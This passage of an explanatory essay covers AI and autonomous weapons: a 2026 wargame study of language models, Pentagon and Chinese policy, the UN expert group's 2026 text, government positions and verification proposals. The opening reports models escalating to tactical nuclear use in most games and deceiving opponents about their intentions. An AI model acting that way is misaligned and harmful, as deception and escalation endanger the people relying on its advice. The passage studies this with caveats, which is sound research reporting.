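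Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen.

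At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields, in 20 of the 21 games. Attacks on cities were much rarer. No model surrendered or made a real concession, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and they deceived each other about their intentions.

Schelling argued that a compellent threat needs a deadline. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games and won none of them, but in games with a fixed end it became far more aggressive as time ran out and won 75 percent. If an opponent relies on advice from a model like this one, a deadline could lead the opponent to attack instead of concede.

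These results do not show that AI would start a nuclear war in 95 percent of crises. The 21 games used only three models and one set of rules, so they are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. The models were told about an opponent, a territory and a way to lose, and they could reasonably treat this as a game to win, since no one would die if they were wrong. The models Payne tested had also learned from human writing, which contains many novels and strategy books in which nuclear crises end badly. No people played the same game for comparison, so the high rate of nuclear use could reflect the rules more than the models.

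In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional US–China crisis in teams, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. Models and people broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them more. The models were older than those Payne tested, and they simulated a team's discussion rather than taking part in one.

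Together, the studies give governments good reason to test a model on many versions of a crisis, with different wording and deadlines, before asking it for advice. They provide little basis for estimating how a president would use that advice.

### National rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although many people think it does. A commander who decides where and when to release a Harpy-like weapon could satisfy it.

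The directive does require realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon twice, before development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including human-supervised defensive guns that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. In 2024 Congress ordered the Pentagon to report approvals and waivers each year, which makes quiet changes harder. But the directive is still a policy, so a defence secretary who wants dominance and speed can rewrite it.

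China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covers almost nothing. Its position papers call a weapon unacceptable only if it meets all five criteria: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expected. No military would want a weapon it could not stop. A swarm that hunts ships by itself but can be recalled would fall outside the definition, so China could support the ban without giving up any of its known programmes.

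### The experts' text of September 2026

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts working under the convention spent three years trying to agree on what rules might contain, and adopted a report on 5 September 2026.

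Defining autonomous weapons was one of the hardest parts of the draft. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Some governments wanted to exclude ordinary "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. The group therefore excluded attacks on a specific target or group of targets that people have chosen. For example, the exclusion covers sending a drone against six tanks that an officer has identified in a field, but not telling it to attack any tank it finds within ten kilometres, because the drone then chooses the target.

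Ireland objected to this exclusion, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The longer and further a weapon flies, the less reliable the officer's original judgement becomes. After two hours, the six tanks may have left and a column of refugees may have arrived. Bangladesh wanted the text to say "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target.

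Before the group adopted the text, its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. He also said the exclusion does not apply when the weapon itself chooses targets from within a class. By that reading, the definition covers a drone that can find and attack targets by itself, even if its owner normally keeps a pilot in charge. This is far broader than China's definition, but China joined the consensus on the text, which is a non-binding working description.

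The text also says that complying with the law of war when using these weapons requires control and human judgement, and that people remain accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text at the end of the talks. It lost its references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise important changes to a weapon's mission. During the March talks, American diplomats had reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care".

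### Where governments stand

The following week, governments said what they wanted next, as recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table summarises their statements, along with Türkiye's from the previous week.

| Country | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
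| Russia | No convincing case for new bans or limits; each state should choose its own form of human control |
| China | Rules should continue to develop within the convention, under a mandate everyone accepts |
| India | More discussion, without stigmatising new technology |
| Israel | More discussion; the text does not prejudge what follows |
| Türkiye | The text should not become the basis for a binding treaty |
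| United Kingdom | A new mandate that keeps broad support |
| France | Could accept treaty negotiations, but would work for a mandate by consensus |
| Austria and Brazil | Negotiate now; Brazil specified a binding protocol |

China's statement was only a few sentences long and proposed no rules, which let Beijing appear more open than Washington or Moscow without committing to anything. The American position was more detailed and partly constructive. US diplomats proposed more meetings each year and specialist subgroups. A government that only wanted to stall might not have suggested these, although more years of expert meetings would also delay a treaty.

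By September, 76 states supported treaty negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Ukraine, which depends on AI-guided drones more than almost any other country, was among those that supported or could accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Its position suggests that a state can use such weapons heavily and still support limits on them, though Ukraine could expect Russia to block those limits.

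In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. The resolution had the support of 163 states, up from 156 for the committee's resolution the year before (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Assembly resolutions are not binding, and small states with no autonomous weapons have the same vote as the states that build them.

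### The Geneva conference

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Human rights groups had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate such a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. A News reports that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028.

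The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A state that agrees to negotiate a treaty has at least accepted that there should be one. The mandate still goes further than the last one, which called only for elements of a possible instrument. But the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and each can block them again in 2028.

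Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. They could negotiate one elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. States negotiated the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, outside the convention after talks there had produced only partial limits. It greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, since the countries under the most pressure to use them would be the least likely to join or remain.

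### A treaty or existing law

All states in the Geneva talks agree that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions. Russia argues that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce violations. A machine does not panic or seek revenge, and a more accurate weapon can spare people nearby. The United States wants to work out how existing rules apply before deciding whether to add any.

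The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, thinks existing rules leave too much unresolved. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The law forbids attacking a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, so a machine would have to recognise when either is the case. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons with unpredictable effects and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. These remain military objects, whereas a bus may carry troops in the morning and children in the afternoon.

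Existing law is least clear on reliability. It forbids indiscriminate weapons but sets no error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate. If a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank once in 100 attacks, one government can call that lawful because its pilots do worse, and another can call it unlawful. A treaty could require specific tests or limit how long a weapon may search for targets. But the September text no longer includes even a general reference to reliability, so a treaty based on it might do little to settle such disagreements.

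Singapore objected to moving too fast because a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have the most capable weapons. Austria replied, in effect, that another round of discussion would not solve what three years had left open. Both points are fair. A weak agreement that includes the United States and China would probably do more about their competition than a strong one that leaves them out, but the strong one may do more for civilians in wars between smaller states.

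The ICRC's rules might restrict the two powers less than their opposition suggests. In a war over Taiwan, autonomous weapons would mostly attack ships, aircraft, missiles and radars, which the rules would allow. The rules would forbid drones that hunt individual soldiers on a landing beach, and a defender short of troops would be reluctant to give those up.

### What outsiders could check

Inspectors can count aircraft and launch tubes, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous. After a software update, a drone that needed a pilot's approval to attack may no longer need it. Inspecting the software would reveal how the weapon recognises targets, which would help an enemy fool it, and the owner could install another version after the inspectors left.

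Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record the evidence for an attack and who ordered it. The owner would keep the record secret but immediately give an outside body a short code calculated from it. Investigators could later check the record against the code to see whether anyone had altered it. A match would not show that the record was accurate in the first place, or that the person who ordered the attack had done more than press a button. Investigators would also need to know which side's weapon had carried out the strike.

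Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to prevent incidents at sea, which forbade simulated attacks on each other's ships and required ships to signal their intentions. It needed no inspectors, because crews could see whether the other side complied. Michael Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Washington and Beijing could agree on minimum distances between armed drones and crewed ships, or keep autonomous weapons out of certain waters in peacetime. Either side could still break these rules at the start of a war, but the rules would be meant to prevent accidental clashes before then.
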